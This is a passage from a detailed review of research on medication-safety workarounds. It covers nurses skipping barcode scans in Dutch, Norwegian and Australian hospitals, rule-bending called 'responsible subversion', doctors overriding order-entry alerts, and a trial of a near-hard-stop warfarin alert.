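In the evening, nurses followed the procedure for only 81 of 1,307 doses. Part of this seems to reflect conditions that evenings share with other busy times. The odds ratio for workarounds in the evening round fell from 8.79 to 3.60 after the researchers adjusted for conditions such as staffing. The afternoon result is less convincing because it comes entirely from the statistical adjustment. Nurses used workarounds for a smaller share of doses in the afternoon than in the morning, yet the adjusted odds are higher.

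The researchers found higher odds of workarounds on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, and suggest that nurses use them to save time on busy days. But in the published counts, workarounds were most common on Sundays, at 70% of doses, and the daily counts add up to 110 doses fewer than the study's total. The table may contain a mistake.

Experience made almost no difference, so the researchers conclude that efforts to prevent workarounds should cover all nurses, though they admit that splitting nurses at two years is crude. The result on barcodes surprised them, since a missing barcode is an obvious reason not to scan. They take it as a sign that Dutch hospitals are doing enough to barcode drugs that arrive without one, but that conclusion is too strong. The share of barcoded drugs varied with the type of hospital, and only one of the four was a teaching hospital, so this was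 in effect a comparison of one hospital with three. The interval, from 0.47 to 3.15, is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction.

Differences between the hospitals also make the staffing result harder to interpret. Nurses averaged four and five patients at two of the hospitals and six and seven at the other two, and each hospital had different software. The researchers allowed for differences between wards but did not include the hospital itself in this model, so some of the apparent effect of staffing may come from the software or habits of particular hospitals.

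Even so, a link between heavy workloads and skipped steps is plausible. Drugs not taken by mouth present a different obstacle. Patients often apply their own creams and use their own inhalers, and the nurse may forget to scan these products. If a nurse mixes a powder into an infusion bag, the barcode may be on the vial and not on the bag.

### Three times the odds of an error

The main question was whether workarounds were associated with errors. After adjusting for other conditions, van der Veen and colleagues found that they were, with an odds ratio of 3.06 (95% interval 2.49 to 3.78). How much the error rate rises depends on how common errors are without a workaround. If nurses made errors in 2% of doses given without one, an odds ratio of 3.06 would imply errors in about 6% of doses given with one. If the starting rate were 10%, it would imply about 25%.

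Omissions, in which the patient never received a prescribed dose, made up 78% of the errors. Another 8% involved drugs that nobody had ordered, and 6% were wrong doses. The researchers did not count injuries. In his thesis, van der Veen cites British research in which between 0.6% and 21% of the administration errors that reached patients harmed them.

The researchers claim only that skipped scans are associated with triple the odds of an error, not that they cause the errors. A busy shift could produce both. A nurse with twelve patients may skip scans to save time and also forget a tablet because she is rushing.

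The researchers anticipated part of this problem. According to the protocol, they planned to adjust for the hospital, ward type, day, time of the round, drug type, how the drug was given and how many drugs the patient was due. They also planned to allow for differences between nurses, so that a few careless ones could not account for the result. But their list omits the number of patients per nurse, which turned out to have one of the strongest links with workarounds. Adjusting for hospital and time of day would capture some of the variation in staffing, but not a shortage on an evening when two nurses are off sick.

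The counts from 2020 allow a rough check of how much of the association staffing could explain. About 61% of the doses with a workaround came from shifts with six or more patients per nurse, compared with 19% of the doses without one. If workarounds had no effect and errors were ten times as common on those shifts, errors would be about 2.4 times as common among doses with a workaround as among doses without one. A tenfold difference seems implausible, and a twofold difference would produce a ratio of only about 1.4. Staffing, at least as the researchers measured it, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole association, but it could explain some of it, as could other pressures that nobody recorded.

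### Why a skipped scan might go with a missing dose

The omissions are harder to explain as a result of skipped scans, because there is nothing to scan when a patient gets no drug. A skipped scan can easily let through a drug that nobody ordered or a wrong dose, but these two kinds of error made up only 14% of the total.

A skipped scan could still lead indirectly to a missed dose. The system records each drug as given when the nurse scans it, so any drug left on the list stands out. A nurse who works from memory and fills in the record later loses that reminder. This is plausible, but the published results do not show how often it happened.

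A medication error can also come before the skipped scan. At three of the four hospitals, pharmacy technicians filled a tray for each patient and sent the trays to the ward, usually once a day. The wards kept only emergency stock. If a tablet was missing from the tray, the nurse could neither scan it nor give it. An observer could then have recorded a missed scan and a missed dose, both caused by the same problem in the pharmacy.

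Some of the overlap may also come from the researchers' definitions. Their protocol gives "Nurse forgets patient or gives medication twice" as an example of a workaround by a nurse who has been disturbed, but this is a slip rather than a workaround, and it is also a medication error. If the observers applied the category as written, they would have counted a forgotten patient as both a workaround and an omission, which would raise the odds ratio whether or not skipping scans is dangerous.

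Whatever explains the association, a hospital that wants to find errors would still do well to look where nurses use workarounds. But the ratio of 3.06 is a poor guide to how many errors would disappear if every nurse scanned every dose. It covers all kinds of error together, and a separate ratio for wrong drugs and wrong doses would better test the effect of skipping the scan.

### Where the errors began in a Norwegian hospital

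*Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice* (Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2021) followed doses from an earlier stage and shows how some omissions arise. Over 32 hours between October 2019 and January 2020, the researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients on two wards of a 700-bed Norwegian hospital, the first in the country to introduce scanning. They counted departures from hospital policy, a wider category than workarounds because it includes slips and equipment failures.

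Nurses at this hospital did work that pharmacy staff did at the Dutch hospitals. Usually on the shift before a drug round, they fetched each patient's drugs from the ward's medication room, stuck barcode labels on those that needed them and put everything into the patient's drawer on a computer cart. Mulac and colleagues found that nurses departed from policy when preparing drugs for 140 patients (66%) and when giving them to 152 (71%). Nurses did not scan 29% of the drugs or 20% of the patients' wristbands.

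Of the 884 drugs, 196 had no barcode, and nurses did not scan another 63 that had one. Three quarters of the unscanned drugs therefore could not have been scanned properly. Among drugs with a barcode, nurses scanned 91%, which is closer to the usual goal of 95% than the rate for all drugs. Barcodes may have seemed not to matter in the Dutch study because the hospitals' pharmacies supplied drugs already barcoded, leaving too few unlabelled drugs to reveal a difference.

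Eleven patients, or 5%, had the wrong drug in their drawer, and the nurse discovered the mistake by scanning. In one case, the drawer held an extended-release tablet where the patient needed an ordinary one. In another, a nurse had taken out Lescol, a cholesterol drug, instead of Losec, which reduces stomach acid. An observer had to step in once, when a nurse was about to give a look-alike drug taken from the medication room. The eleven cases are better evidence than the Dutch odds ratio of what a skipped scan can let through, because in each one the nurse caught a specific mistake by scanning. But eleven is a small number, and Mulac and colleagues did not compare error rates for scanned and unscanned drugs.

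Eighty patients had at least one drug missing from the drawer. The nurse fetched the drug during the round for 55 of them, and the other 25 did not get it. Some drugs were missing because inhalers, eye drops and infusion bags did not fit in the small drawers, and the medication room was a long walk from most of the patients. These omissions resulted from how the ward prepared its drugs, so scanning every drug at the bedside would not have prevented them.

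The nurses knew the purpose of the study, and some said they were scanning only because the observers were there. Ordinary scanning rates were therefore probably lower than the researchers recorded. The hospital had no other way to check these rates because its software kept no override logs or scanning statistics. The findings on drug preparation problems are more reliable because the nurses had usually finished preparing the drugs before the observers arrived.

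### Does scanning take longer?

Several of the Norwegian nurses said they did not scan every day and tended to stop scanning when the ward was busy because it slowed them down. The scanners had wires, so a nurse could scan a patient's wristband only by pushing the bulky cart into the room. When a patient needed only one tablet, nurses often left the cart in the corridor and did not scan the patient. After each drug, they also had to click several times on the laptop's touchpad and wait for a slow program to respond. In 28 of the 213 observations, the laptop's battery was low.

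Scanning need not lengthen the drug round. Barakat and Franklin's *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (2020) compared two similar surgical wards at a British hospital, one with scanning and one without. The rounds appeared to take about as long on both, and nurses with scanners may have spent less time on each dose. They also made fewer trips to the medicines room. Mulac and colleagues report that the British nurses scanned 95% of the drugs that had a barcode and confirmed every patient's identity. The comparison was small, and two wards can differ in many ways besides their scanners, but it suggests that some of the delay nurses complain about comes from the carts, the software and the distance to the drugs, all of which a hospital can change.

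Staffing is more expensive to change. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest that hospitals review how many patients each nurse has on each shift. They also propose giving the drug round to pharmacy technicians, who would have no other duties to rush them. Technicians would cost money and know less about the patients, and the researchers say a randomised trial, or a study that tracks wards over time, is needed to show whether the idea works. There is good evidence that workarounds are more common when nurses have more patients, but no direct evidence yet of how many would stop if nurses had fewer.

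## Two Australian hospitals where nurses bent rules to be good nurses

Heavy workloads and faulty equipment explain many skipped scans, but nurses also leave out steps because they believe it is better for the patient. Debono and colleagues, whose 2025 study supplied the earlier examples of hard and soft stops, mainly wanted to learn how nurses at two Australian teaching hospitals felt about leaving out steps. The prescribed process in the study has no scanning step. Nurses were supposed to wheel a computer cart to the bedside, open the patient's electronic record and check the drug and the patient against it.

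The fieldwork covered six wards, three at each hospital. One researcher observed all or part of 91 shifts, including 12 night shifts. On 61 of them she followed a particular nurse, and on the other 30 she watched the ward in general. The team also held 46 interviews and seven focus groups. The 113 participants were 106 nurses and seven staff who had introduced or supported the software.

Debono and colleagues mapped how nurses at each hospital were supposed to give drugs, using written policies, training sessions and advice from the software staff. When a nurse departed from this process, they explored the reason with the nurse before deciding whether it was a workaround. The Dutch observers had compared their notes with written procedures, a method that can reveal a departure but not the reason for it. But Debono and colleagues were looking for the variety of workarounds, and did not measure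 how often each one happened or whether patients were harmed.

The article gives no dates for the fieldwork, but *Learning the rules of the game* (Debono, 2014), a doctoral thesis, reports on the same six wards, so the observations are at least eleven years older than the article. The ethics approval numbers suggest the project began in about 2009 or 2010. Some of the equipment has probably changed since then, though nurses may still face the same dilemmas.

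### The cart outside the isolation room

Hospitals isolate patients who carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria or whose immune systems are too weak to fight infection. The researchers often saw nurses leave the computer cart outside these patients' rooms. One nurse said she had to weigh the risk of spreading two resistant bacteria, MRSA and VRE, against the risk of not checking the five rights properly.

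*Applying the Theoretical Domains Framework to identify barriers and targeted interventions* (Debono, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) uses 19 interviews from the same project to explain why nurses felt they had to choose between two rules. Infection rules required staff to leave equipment in the isolation room or disinfect it on the way out. The wards had too few carts to leave one in each room, and the carts were slow to clean. A nurse could have obeyed both rules by cleaning the cart every time, but on a busy morning there were not even enough carts for every nurse. Leaving the cart outside saved time and reduced the risk of infection, so it is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

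The nurses knew their workarounds made medication errors more likely, so they took other steps to compensate, which Debono and colleagues call secondary workarounds. Some nurses wrote the names of the drugs on paper, labelled the medicine cup with the patient's details or memorised the record. Others printed the record, took it into the room and threw it away there. Sometimes a colleague stood at the door and read out the record while the nurse prepared and gave the drug, particularly for controlled drugs such as morphine.

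Some of these substitutes are safer than others. When a colleague reads from the door, the nurse still checks against the live record and can stop if something does not match. A printout misses any change a doctor makes after the nurse prints it. Relying on memory is weaker still, because a nurse who has confused two drugs may confidently remember the wrong one.

Besides the risk of infection, nurses worried that patients would trip over the cart in crowded rooms, so they left it behind. At night, its noise and bright screen could wake patients or agitate confused ones. One nurse preferred to check doses in the quiet of the drug room because patients' questions at the bedside made it easy to lose track.

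### The drug on an expired order

Nurses at these hospitals were supposed to give drugs only on a current order, but sometimes an order had expired and the nurse could not get a doctor to come to the ward. Nurses described feeling torn between giving the drug to help the patient and withholding it to protect themselves from discipline.

One workaround the researchers listed was giving drugs on orders that were still active in the software but that nurses believed had legally expired. The software allowed this, so the nurses were bypassing only a rule.

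The case of the expired order is better evidence than the isolation room that nurses acted for the patient's sake. The nurse at the isolation room also saved herself some work, but the nurse with the expired order took a professional risk that she could have avoided by withholding the drug. Her motive may still have been mixed, since she might have had to explain a missed dose.

The nurse may have been wrong despite her good intentions. If a patient has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years, a doctor would probably renew the order. But an order for an antibiotic or a strong painkiller may have an expiry date so that a doctor has to decide whether the patient still needs the drug. The nurse may not know whether the doctor forgot to renew the order or meant it to lapse. Debono and colleagues do not report what happened to patients who received, or missed, a drug in this situation.

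The nurses did not think they could bend every rule. They said they could give morphine into a vein only if a patient had severe chest pain and a doctor was present. The nurse does not have to make the medical decision alone when a doctor is in the room.

### A dose marked "delayed"

The software at both hospitals showed a signal when a dose was overdue. Nurses could record a dose as given, withheld, delayed or not given, and some marked overdue doses as "delayed" to make the signal disappear.

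This made the nurse look less behind, but the patient was still waiting for the drug. The entry was true, because the dose was late, and the software offered it as a normal choice. Someone reading the log could not tell whether the nurse was waiting for the pharmacy to send the drug or only wanted to clear the screen. Clearing the signal also removed a reminder, so if an emergency called the nurse away, her colleagues would be less likely to notice that the patient had not had the drug.

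Other entries made the record look better than the work had been, partly for the patient's benefit. When nurses gave doses early and signed for them later, for example, the record showed the doses as on time. Some nurses did this because the software's standard times did not fit the ward's mealtimes, or because a patient in pain wanted paracetamol before the software would allow it. They told colleagues informally so that no one would give a second dose. The software staff acknowledged that they could see what nurses had entered but had to infer what had happened.

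In her thesis, Debono concludes that nurses used workarounds mainly to be, or be seen as, good nurses, which to them meant being quick, safe, attentive to the patient and a good colleague. A nurse who leaves the cart outside an isolation room can claim to be several of these at once, while marking a dose "delayed" to clear the signal only makes her look quick.

### Two ways of showing that a drug is late

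The two hospitals displayed overdue doses differently and also divided up the nursing work differently.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the overdue signal appeared | Next to the patient's name in the ward list | Inside the patient's own record |
| Who gave a patient's drugs | One nurse, assigned for the shift | A team of nurses with a leader |
| How the hospital mainly covered staff shortages | Overtime, agency nurses and casual pool nurses | Nurses moved from other wards |
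| How nurses tended to see the signal | As a personal failure | As a reminder |

At Hospital A, anyone who opened the ward list could see which patients had overdue drugs. A staffing book, and on some wards a whiteboard in the main office, showed each patient's nurse, so it was easy to work out who was behind. Managers rarely reprimanded anyone formally, but nurses worried that they would look lazy or unable to cope. One recalled, "I was beside myself when I saw that clock." Another, quoted by Debono and colleagues (2017), described feeling slower than everyone else after reaching only the second patient by nine o'clock and seeing clocks beside four names.

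At Hospital B, the signal for an overdue drug appeared only when someone opened the patient's record, and the team shared responsibility for the dose. Nurses there generally saw the signal as a useful prompt. One liked that an overdue drug turned red, because it warned nurses that they had forgotten a dose or that the ward had run out of the drug.

The signals carried much the same information, but at Hospital A it was public and pointed to one person. Because the hospitals differed in both display and staffing, it is impossible to say which mattered more. Moving the signal at Hospital A without changing the staffing would have separated the two, but the researchers only observed the wards. Reactions also varied between wards, so local attitudes probably played a part. A drawback of a less prominent signal is that nurses may take longer to notice a late dose.

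The quieter signal at Hospital B did not end the rush either. At both hospitals, nurses used workarounds to avoid giving drugs late. One nurse put each patient's tablets in a cup, covered it with a second cup, marked it with the bed number and lined up several patients' cups to hand out one after another.

### Pride in expertise and fear of blame

Many nurses were proud of their workarounds and described them as resourceful or "thinking outside the box". Some also saw them as a sign of trust. One nurse felt respected when a colleague skipped the second nurse's check at the bedside, because it showed confidence in her work.

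Another nurse argued that patients would die waiting for their medicines if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, but always took a colleague along for the more complex or dangerous ones. The claim about deaths is surely an exaggeration, but it may be sensible to save the second nurse for the riskiest drugs. Debono and colleagues cite research suggesting that a second check adds little unless the second nurse makes it independently. But a nurse who signs as a witness without watching is recording a check that did not happen.

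The same study also found considerable unease about workarounds. Nurses lowered their voices and called their own workarounds "naughty" or "dodgy". One nurse, whom the researcher had seen using workarounds, denied ever doing so in a private interview, then agreed in a group discussion with senior staff that they were a normal part of the job. A study based only on interviews would have recorded this nurse as following the rules.

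Many nurses feared that they alone would be blamed. They believed managers tacitly expected them to break some rules but would not support them if a patient came to harm. In one conversation, nurses discussed a policy that only permanent staff could hold a ward's keys. The hospital nevertheless sent casual nurses to wards and sometimes put them in charge. One casual nurse expected to be "hung out to dry" if anything went wrong on such a shift.

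These are the nurses' accounts of what managers wanted. The only other participants were the seven software staff, so the study can't show whether managers knew about particular workarounds or had decided to tolerate them. But a nurse who expects no support has good reason to keep a workaround quiet, whatever the managers think.

### Learning each ward's habits

Casual pool nurses work on whichever ward needs them. One explained that on each ward "you play by their rules", and others said they adopted local workarounds to avoid disrupting the team. Other wards had a reputation for keeping strictly to policy. Some nurses admired this, but others pointed out that nurses on one strict ward often worked through their breaks and went home late. Workarounds were more common on wards where nurses looked lazy if they left tasks for the next shift.

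Seniority helped keep these habits going. In some units, senior nurses often left the cart behind, and one nurse said in the 2017 paper that it was not a younger nurse's place to ask whether they were going to take it. In their 2013 review, Debono and colleagues also found that nurses pass on workarounds informally, particularly from senior to junior staff. New graduates are easily persuaded because the procedure they learned at university seems impossible to follow on the ward. One nurse accepted that the five rights were important but asked which mattered most, since there was not time for them all.

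A habit can become more dangerous when a newcomer copies it. The 2013 review describes studies in which nurses skipped identity checks more often on long-term wards, apparently because they knew their patients. A nurse who has looked after the same man for three months is unlikely to mistake him for his neighbour. A pool nurse on her first evening there might, but she sees that nobody on the ward checks wristbands and may copy the habit without the familiarity that made it fairly safe. Researchers use the term "drift" for the gradual process by which such departures come to seem normal.

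### Responsible subversion

The idea that nurses break rules for their patients' benefit is much older than the Australian study. In 1990, Hutchinson called this "responsible subversion". She had been studying unprofessional behaviour among hospital nurses and went on to interview 21 nurses from four clinical areas. She concluded that whether nurses bent rules depended on their knowledge, ideology and experience, and she divided the process into four phases: evaluating, predicting, rule-bending and covering. Covering presumably means that the nurse hides what she did or protects herself from the consequences.

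Some of these nurses went further than the Australians who used expired orders. *Nurses resisting information technology* (Timmons, 2003) reports that they changed prescriptions or wrote new ones without consulting a doctor, and that some of what they did was illegal. A nurse needs to know much more to write a prescription safely than to use an expired order, because she is choosing the treatment herself instead of continuing one that a doctor chose.

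The term "responsible subversion" is still in use. HealthLeaders, a news site for hospital managers, reported on a survey in which a researcher named Gary asked 106 critical care nurses to describe a time when a policy did not fit a patient's needs. She found many examples of it, often in emergencies or at the end of a patient's life. The survey was unpublished at the time, and it could not show how common such cases were because it specifically asked for them.

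Calling the behaviour "responsible" assumes that the nurse's stated reason is the real one. In *The moral work of subversion*, Bloom and White (2015) argue that people in organisations often find a moral justification for bending a rule after they have done it. They mention a study in which nurses regularly lied to patients and commonly explained the lies as harmless or necessary. Their argument is mainly theoretical, but it applies to the Australian interviews, in which nurses were often explaining something they had already done.

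One way to test a nurse's stated reason for breaking a rule is to see whether she follows the rule when that reason is absent. If she leaves the cart outside isolation rooms but takes it to every other bedside, she is probably worried about infection. If she also leaves it in the corridor on busy evenings, saving time is at least part of the explanation. Debono and colleagues saw nurses leave carts outside in both situations, but do not report whether they were the same nurses. One nurse, whom the researcher had just watched finish an evening round, said that in the mornings "I try to do the right thing".

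### What a nurse can know when she makes an exception

A nurse at the bedside knows things that the people who wrote the rule could not, such as that the patient is in pain, confused or finally asleep, or that nobody is answering the doctor's phone. One of the Australian nurses described constantly asking what was better and safer for the patient. But to answer that, a nurse has to compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it, and she can usually see only the harm of following it.

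Part of the problem is that a patient's record can change while a nurse is working. At Hospital B, several people could use the same record at once. One nurse gave a drug, went to sign for it and found that a doctor had cancelled the order. The nurse was following the procedure by signing after giving the drug, but still missed the change. Working from a printout or from memory leaves more time for an order to change without the nurse knowing.

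Experience is a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose a shortcut injures one patient in 1,000. A nurse who takes it 200 times has about an 82% chance of never injuring anyone (0.999 to the power of 200), so she can't infer much about its safety from a clean record. She may also never hear about an injury that appears on the next shift, or that looks like part of the patient's illness. A night nurse, commenting on a blog post by Foley, an editor at the *American Journal of Nursing*, wrote that decisions made when doctors were hard to reach had always been in the patients' interest. That may be true, but the nurse can't establish it from memory.

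None of the 58 studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed in 2013 had measured a benefit of workarounds to patient safety, although some suggested that there was one. One study found that nurses who skipped the identity check were more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug. According to the article that Foley discusses, benefits are hard to measure while nurses hide their workarounds, and nurses need a safe way to report the rules they break for a patient's sake. HealthLeaders notes that electronic charts make the problem worse because nurses tick a box to show that they did a task and do not explain how.

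Some nurses challenge the rules openly. In *Nurses’ Experiences of Rebel Nurse Leadership in Psychiatric Care*, a recent interview study, psychiatric nurses often used evidence to persuade colleagues that an established routine was not working. Their colleagues could then point out something they had missed, which doesn't happen when a nurse quietly gives a drug on an expired order.

Debono and colleagues propose that hospitals decide in advance how much discretion nurses have under each policy, using a scheme adapted from rules for prescribing antibiotics. Nurses could work around a "green" policy if this helped the patient and they guarded against any new risks. They would need guidance from a senior colleague to work around an "orange" policy, and could never work around a "red" one. The people sorting the policies could consult infection rates and error reports that no single nurse sees.

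The researchers have not tested the scheme, and the expired order shows how much detail it would need. If the hospital classed that policy as orange, the nurse could ask a senior nurse for advice at three in the morning. But the senior nurse may also lack the authority to renew the order, so the hospital would still have to say which doctor to call and what the nurse may give while waiting.

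## Order-entry warnings, including one that doctors could not dismiss

Doctors bypass safeguards too, usually by dismissing a warning from the order-entry system. Because the system logs each override, researchers have counted overrides across hundreds of thousands of warnings and checked patients' records to judge whether the doctors were right to dismiss them.

### How the software produces a warning

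An order-entry system contains rules, each of which pairs a condition with a message. For example, a message about bleeding might appear if a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes a blood thinner. Bell, Khimji and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of such warnings in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) and sorted them into types. The main ones are:

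| Type of warning | What the software compares with the order |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The other drugs the patient takes |
| Allergy | The allergies in the patient's record |
| Dose | The normal range for the drug |
| Laboratory | Recent test results, such as kidney function |
| Duplicate | Orders already in the system |
| Formulary | A list of the drugs that the hospital or insurer prefers |

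*Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes a primary care system with rules covering five kinds of drug injury, including damage to the liver or kidneys. If an order met a rule's conditions, a warning with suggestions appeared while the doctor was still writing the prescription. The doctor could go ahead anyway, change the order, drop it or request a laboratory test.

Other systems use passive warnings, which appear on the screen without interrupting the doctor or needing a response. Some use hard stops, which give the doctor less choice. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, count a warning as a hard stop even if a third party, such as a pharmacist, can override it.

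Many false warnings come from errors in the record or in the timing. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* that outdated drug lists set off false warnings in Saudi hospitals. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a 2025 study, describes a message telling doctors to check which drugs a new patient took at home. The message appeared whenever a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part.

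### How often doctors dismiss warnings, and how often they are right

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) provided the standard early figure in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. They reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety warnings. They thought many of these overrides were justified, and they distinguished appropriate warnings from useful ones. An accurate warning can still give no new information to a doctor who, for instance, has prescribed the same two drugs together for years and monitors the patient's blood.

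Karen Nanji, an anaesthetist at Massachusetts General Hospital, led two larger studies. The first covered outpatient clinics in the Boston area. HealthExec's *Study* reports that 2,004,069 drug orders produced 157,483 warnings, and clinicians overrode 82,889 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that 53% of the overrides were appropriate. The second study covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate warnings. About 60% of those overrides were appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

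Three other studies each looked at one type of warning. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction warnings in primary care from 2009 to 2011, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers warnings about drugs and kidney function. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* is a 2023 study of one hospital.

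| Setting | Warnings overridden | Overrides that reviewers thought appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston-area outpatients, all types | 53% | 53% |
| Primary care, interactions | 60% | 68% of a sample of 496 |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78% | 29% of a sample of 289 |
| Teaching hospital, several types | 73% | About 60% |
| Hospital inpatients, interactions | 92% | Not given |

The first and third rows probably cover the same 1,718 prescribers, so they are not independent. The 68% in the second row comes from an unusual sample, drawn from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often.

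Acceptance rates also differ widely by type of warning, which averages don't show. At the teaching hospital, reviewers accepted only 2.2% of the overrides of kidney warnings and 26.4% of those based on the patient's age. Reviewers in the outpatient kidney study accepted 29%, usually because the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily. Reviewers apply their own criteria and see only the chart, so the doctor may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down.

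In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, more than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. About a fifth risked serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal, and a sixth risked damage to the heart. Research in intensive care units found that inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with an actual or potential drug injury.

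Logs can also make doctors look more compliant than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, a 2022 study, found that many doctors who seemed to accept a warning later ordered the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

### Nine dangers among 99 warnings

A warning system can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it interrupts a doctor. Suppose doctors enter 1,000 orders, 10 of them dangerous. If the system flags 9 of the dangerous orders and 90 of the 990 safe ones, 90 of its 99 warnings are false.

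| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 90 | 99 |
| No warning | 1 | 900 | 901 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This system catches 90% of the dangerous orders and correctly passes 91% of the safe ones. But only 1 order in 100 is dangerous, so 1,000 orders produce about 99 warnings, of which only 9 are for dangerous orders. A doctor who dismisses all 99 without reading them is right 91% of the time, but all ten dangerous orders go through, including the one that had no warning, just as they would if the hospital had no warnings.

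The 91% is misleading because it gives equal weight to reading a false warning, which takes a few seconds, and ignoring a true one, which may injure a patient.

The example also shows why a high override rate is hard to interpret. A doctor who read every warning and always decided correctly would still override 90 of the 99, or 91%. The 92% override rate in the 2023 hospital study could therefore mean that doctors were careful and most warnings were unnecessary, or that doctors carelessly dismissed warnings they should have followed. Researchers would have to review individual overrides to tell which.

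Real systems may do better than this one. In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians overrode 53% of warnings and reviewers disagreed with 47% of those overrides. So about a quarter of all warnings (0.53 × 0.47) should have led to a change but did not, far more than one in eleven. However, some of the overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate may not have put anyone at serious risk.

A hospital can make its warnings more believable by showing fewer of them, but it will then miss more dangers. Suppose a stricter version of the system flags 7 of the dangerous orders and 14 of the safe ones, so one warning in three is true. If doctors act on 90% of the true warnings, they stop 6.3 dangerous orders in every 1,000. The original system would stop more only if doctors acted on more than 70% of its nine true warnings. Which system is safer therefore depends on how much the original's 76 extra false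 warnings reduce doctors' attention.

### Do repeated warnings lower attention?

Researchers often blame high override rates on this loss of attention, which they call "alert fatigue". But Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined it in a measurable way. That review used the number of warnings, a supposed cause of fatigue rather than a sign of it. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

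In the outpatient kidney study, prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer kidney warnings in three years overrode 70% of them on average, while those who triggered more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Fatigue could explain the difference. However, the second group had only 40 people, who triggered almost half of the 4,120 warnings, or around 50 each. That is between one and two a month, which is probably too few to cause fatigue on their own, though these prescribers also received other kinds of warning. They may instead have treated more patients with kidney disease and trusted their own judgement.

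Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of warning, which should be similar if doctors had stopped reading warnings. In an earlier study, the rates differed a good deal. Doctors made the most inappropriate overrides with interaction warnings, although they did not override these most often. Ray and colleagues think the doctors may have underestimated the danger of interactions, or the warnings may have been badly designed.

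What a hospital should do depends on why doctors dismiss warnings. If they are tired of warnings, showing fewer should help. If they misjudge one kind of danger, the hospital would do better to explain how serious it is, and removing warnings could let more dangerous orders through. The comparison isn't conclusive, since doctors could also tire of one type of warning and keep reading the rest.

Earlier studies disagree about whether doctors accept fewer warnings when they see more of them. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from baseline in the share of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has validated this measure yet. False warnings could plausibly reduce attention, and researchers have the same concern about alarms on bedside monitors, but the evidence from order-entry systems does not show how large the effect is.

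Warnings seem to change what doctors prescribe. Bell and colleagues found improvements in 58 of the 69 studies they reviewed. Randomised trials, the stronger design, showed improvements less often (8 of 13) than other studies (50 of 56). Most studies also failed the reviewers' quality criteria. Only 11 measured what happened to patients, and seven of those found a benefit. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a December 2025 review, found favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of warnings meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments.

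### A trial of a warning that blocked the order

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested whether a stronger warning would stop more clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common type of anti-inflammatory painkiller. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), some clinicians had to respond to the warning before continuing, while others saw an ordinary passive one. Clinicians gave up the order after 25% of the warnings that required a response and 28% of the passive ones, so requiring a response did not help.

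The other trial tested a warning that blocked orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim or Septra. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In a Penn Medicine press release, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The interaction was therefore a good test, because a warning about it was unlikely to be trivial.

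The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers gave each clinician a random number, ranked them by it and assigned the top half to get the new warning. The analysis covered 1,971 people, nearly all of them trainee doctors. The control group kept the existing arrangement, in which a pharmacist telephoned any clinician who ordered both drugs.

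For clinicians in the group that received the new warning, the software stopped any order that prescribed both drugs at once, or either drug to a patient already taking the other. Strom and Schinnar (2011) reproduce the message in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, where the combination is "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician with an urgent case could phone the pharmacy. The software also accepted the order if the clinician entered one specific reason, preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Because of these two exceptions, the researchers called the warning a "nearly hard stop".

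The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. For the control group, they used the orders that would have set off the warning.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered a warning, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Warnings analysed | 194 | 148 |
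| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar say that, after adjustment, clinicians who saw the new warning were 88% less likely to reorder the drug. That figure comes from an odds ratio, which overstates the reduction because reordering was so common. The unadjusted reorder rate about halved, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

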